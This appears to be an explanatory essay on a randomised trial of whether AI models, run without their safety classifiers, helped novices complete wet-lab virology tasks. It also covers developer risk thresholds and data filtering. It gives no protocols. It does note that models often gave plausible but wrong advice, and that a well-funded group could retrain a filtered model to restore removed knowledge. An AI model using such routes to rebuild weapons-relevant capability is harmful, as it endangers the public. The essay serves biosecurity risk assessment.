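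Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods. For each task, they were given a goal and a list of available materials, some irrelevant, and had to work out the rest. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

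The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Kept cells alive to the required standard | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

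The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, but two more completions would have put it ahead. So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have about a 36% chance of detecting the difference if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

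To get more from the data, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks, including two simpler ones outside the core sequence, in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners succeed at a task without AI, this implies that about 28% would succeed with it. The range around that figure runs from 15% to 52%, so AI could lower their chances of success or more than double them.

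The trial therefore doesn't show a large benefit or rule out a moderate one, but it does make a huge benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future trial that finds a fivefold benefit, and they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A benefit that large is well outside the range for the mid-2025 models.

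Hong and colleagues chose the combined analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but other results agree with it. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and people in that group succeeded with the cells about six days sooner. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, without helping many more of them finish in eight weeks.

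The trial also left out parts of a real project. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask participants to join the steps into one process.

### Missing know-how or bad advice

The usual explanation for the disappointing results is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A biologist can often tell by looking whether cells are healthy, and has learned to handle them without letting in bacteria. Similarly, robots with broad training still need practice at each precise task. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a model could reproduce everything in the textbooks and still not make a beginner competent.

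This fits with both groups of participants rating YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Benchmarks also suggest that the models knew a lot. METR (2026) notes that one of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

The results for the separate tasks fit less well. Hong and colleagues expected keeping cells alive to be hard because it relies on know-how usually learned from a mentor. Yet more than half of the participants managed it without AI, and it was the task where AI helped most clearly. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is choosing the right pieces and materials. Those choices can be made at a desk, but the models often got them wrong.

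Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, came to a similar conclusion after analysing the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge wasn't the only obstacle. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If so, the trial underestimates what a beginner could do with a current model. It's unclear by how much, because beginners may still be unable to carry out good advice.

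Beginners also have trouble using a model well. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on a test of virology troubleshooting. Beginners using AI averaged 28%, about half the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored on their own. Leading experts averaged 22%. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the newspaper that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Beginners often can't spot such mistakes, though an expert might.

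AI helps beginners much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight kinds of computer-based task in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Part of the difference between this figure and the 1.42 may arise because the first measures correct answers and the second measures completed laboratory tasks. Still, a model's effect on written answers does not necessarily carry over to the bench.

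Tacit knowledge may not be much of a safeguard even where it is needed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills, so a lack of experience is a weak defence. The high success rate with cells supports their claim about basic skills. The very low rate of completing all three tasks suggests that a longer sequence is still hard for most beginners in eight weeks, though someone with more time could keep practising.

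No later laboratory trial appears to have tested beginners with 2026 models. Repeating the trial with current models would be informative even if it were no larger, because the researchers now know how few people finish and could allow more time or choose tasks better suited in difficulty.

### Help for people who already have a laboratory

Developers have to judge biological risk without waiting for such a trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. It describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

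In June 2026, Anthropic placed its model Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to cause harm. In September, it also placed a newer version, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

The June judgement and the trial need not conflict, because they concern different models and different people. A well-resourced group already has a laboratory and trained staff. Its members have the tacit knowledge that beginners lack, can ask precise questions, and can spot many of the wrong answers. They may still lack specialist knowledge, which a language model can supply. The same advice could therefore be far more useful to them than to the participants in the trial.

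Anthropic's claim that its models have reached CB-1 is harder to reconcile with the trial, because that threshold concerns help for people with a basic technical background. The trial included Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic released that model in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model could significantly help such people, and it adopted stricter protections as a precaution. The trial did not find a large benefit, but it was too small to show that the precaution was unnecessary. Later models may also be capable enough to justify the claim that they have reached CB-1.

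For these judgements, Anthropic relies heavily on experts who work with a model and assess its advice, which is a different kind of evidence from a randomised trial. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR points out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these evaluations, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, the result could depend a good deal on who they were and how skilfully they used the model.

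Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by launching Fable 5, its model for the general public, with almost all biology questions blocked. This also blocked a great deal of legitimate research. Filtering the training data would hinder such research too if it removed knowledge that biologists need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for models that stay under a company's control. The company could train the model without the dangerous facts, keep those facts in a separate database, and give the model access to it only when working for trusted users.

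For published models, filtering gives the least protection against the groups Anthropic worries about most. A well-funded team could collect the missing text, retrain the model for a small additional cost, and put its advice into practice. A beginner would struggle to assemble the text, and might not be able to use the model's advice in a laboratory anyway.
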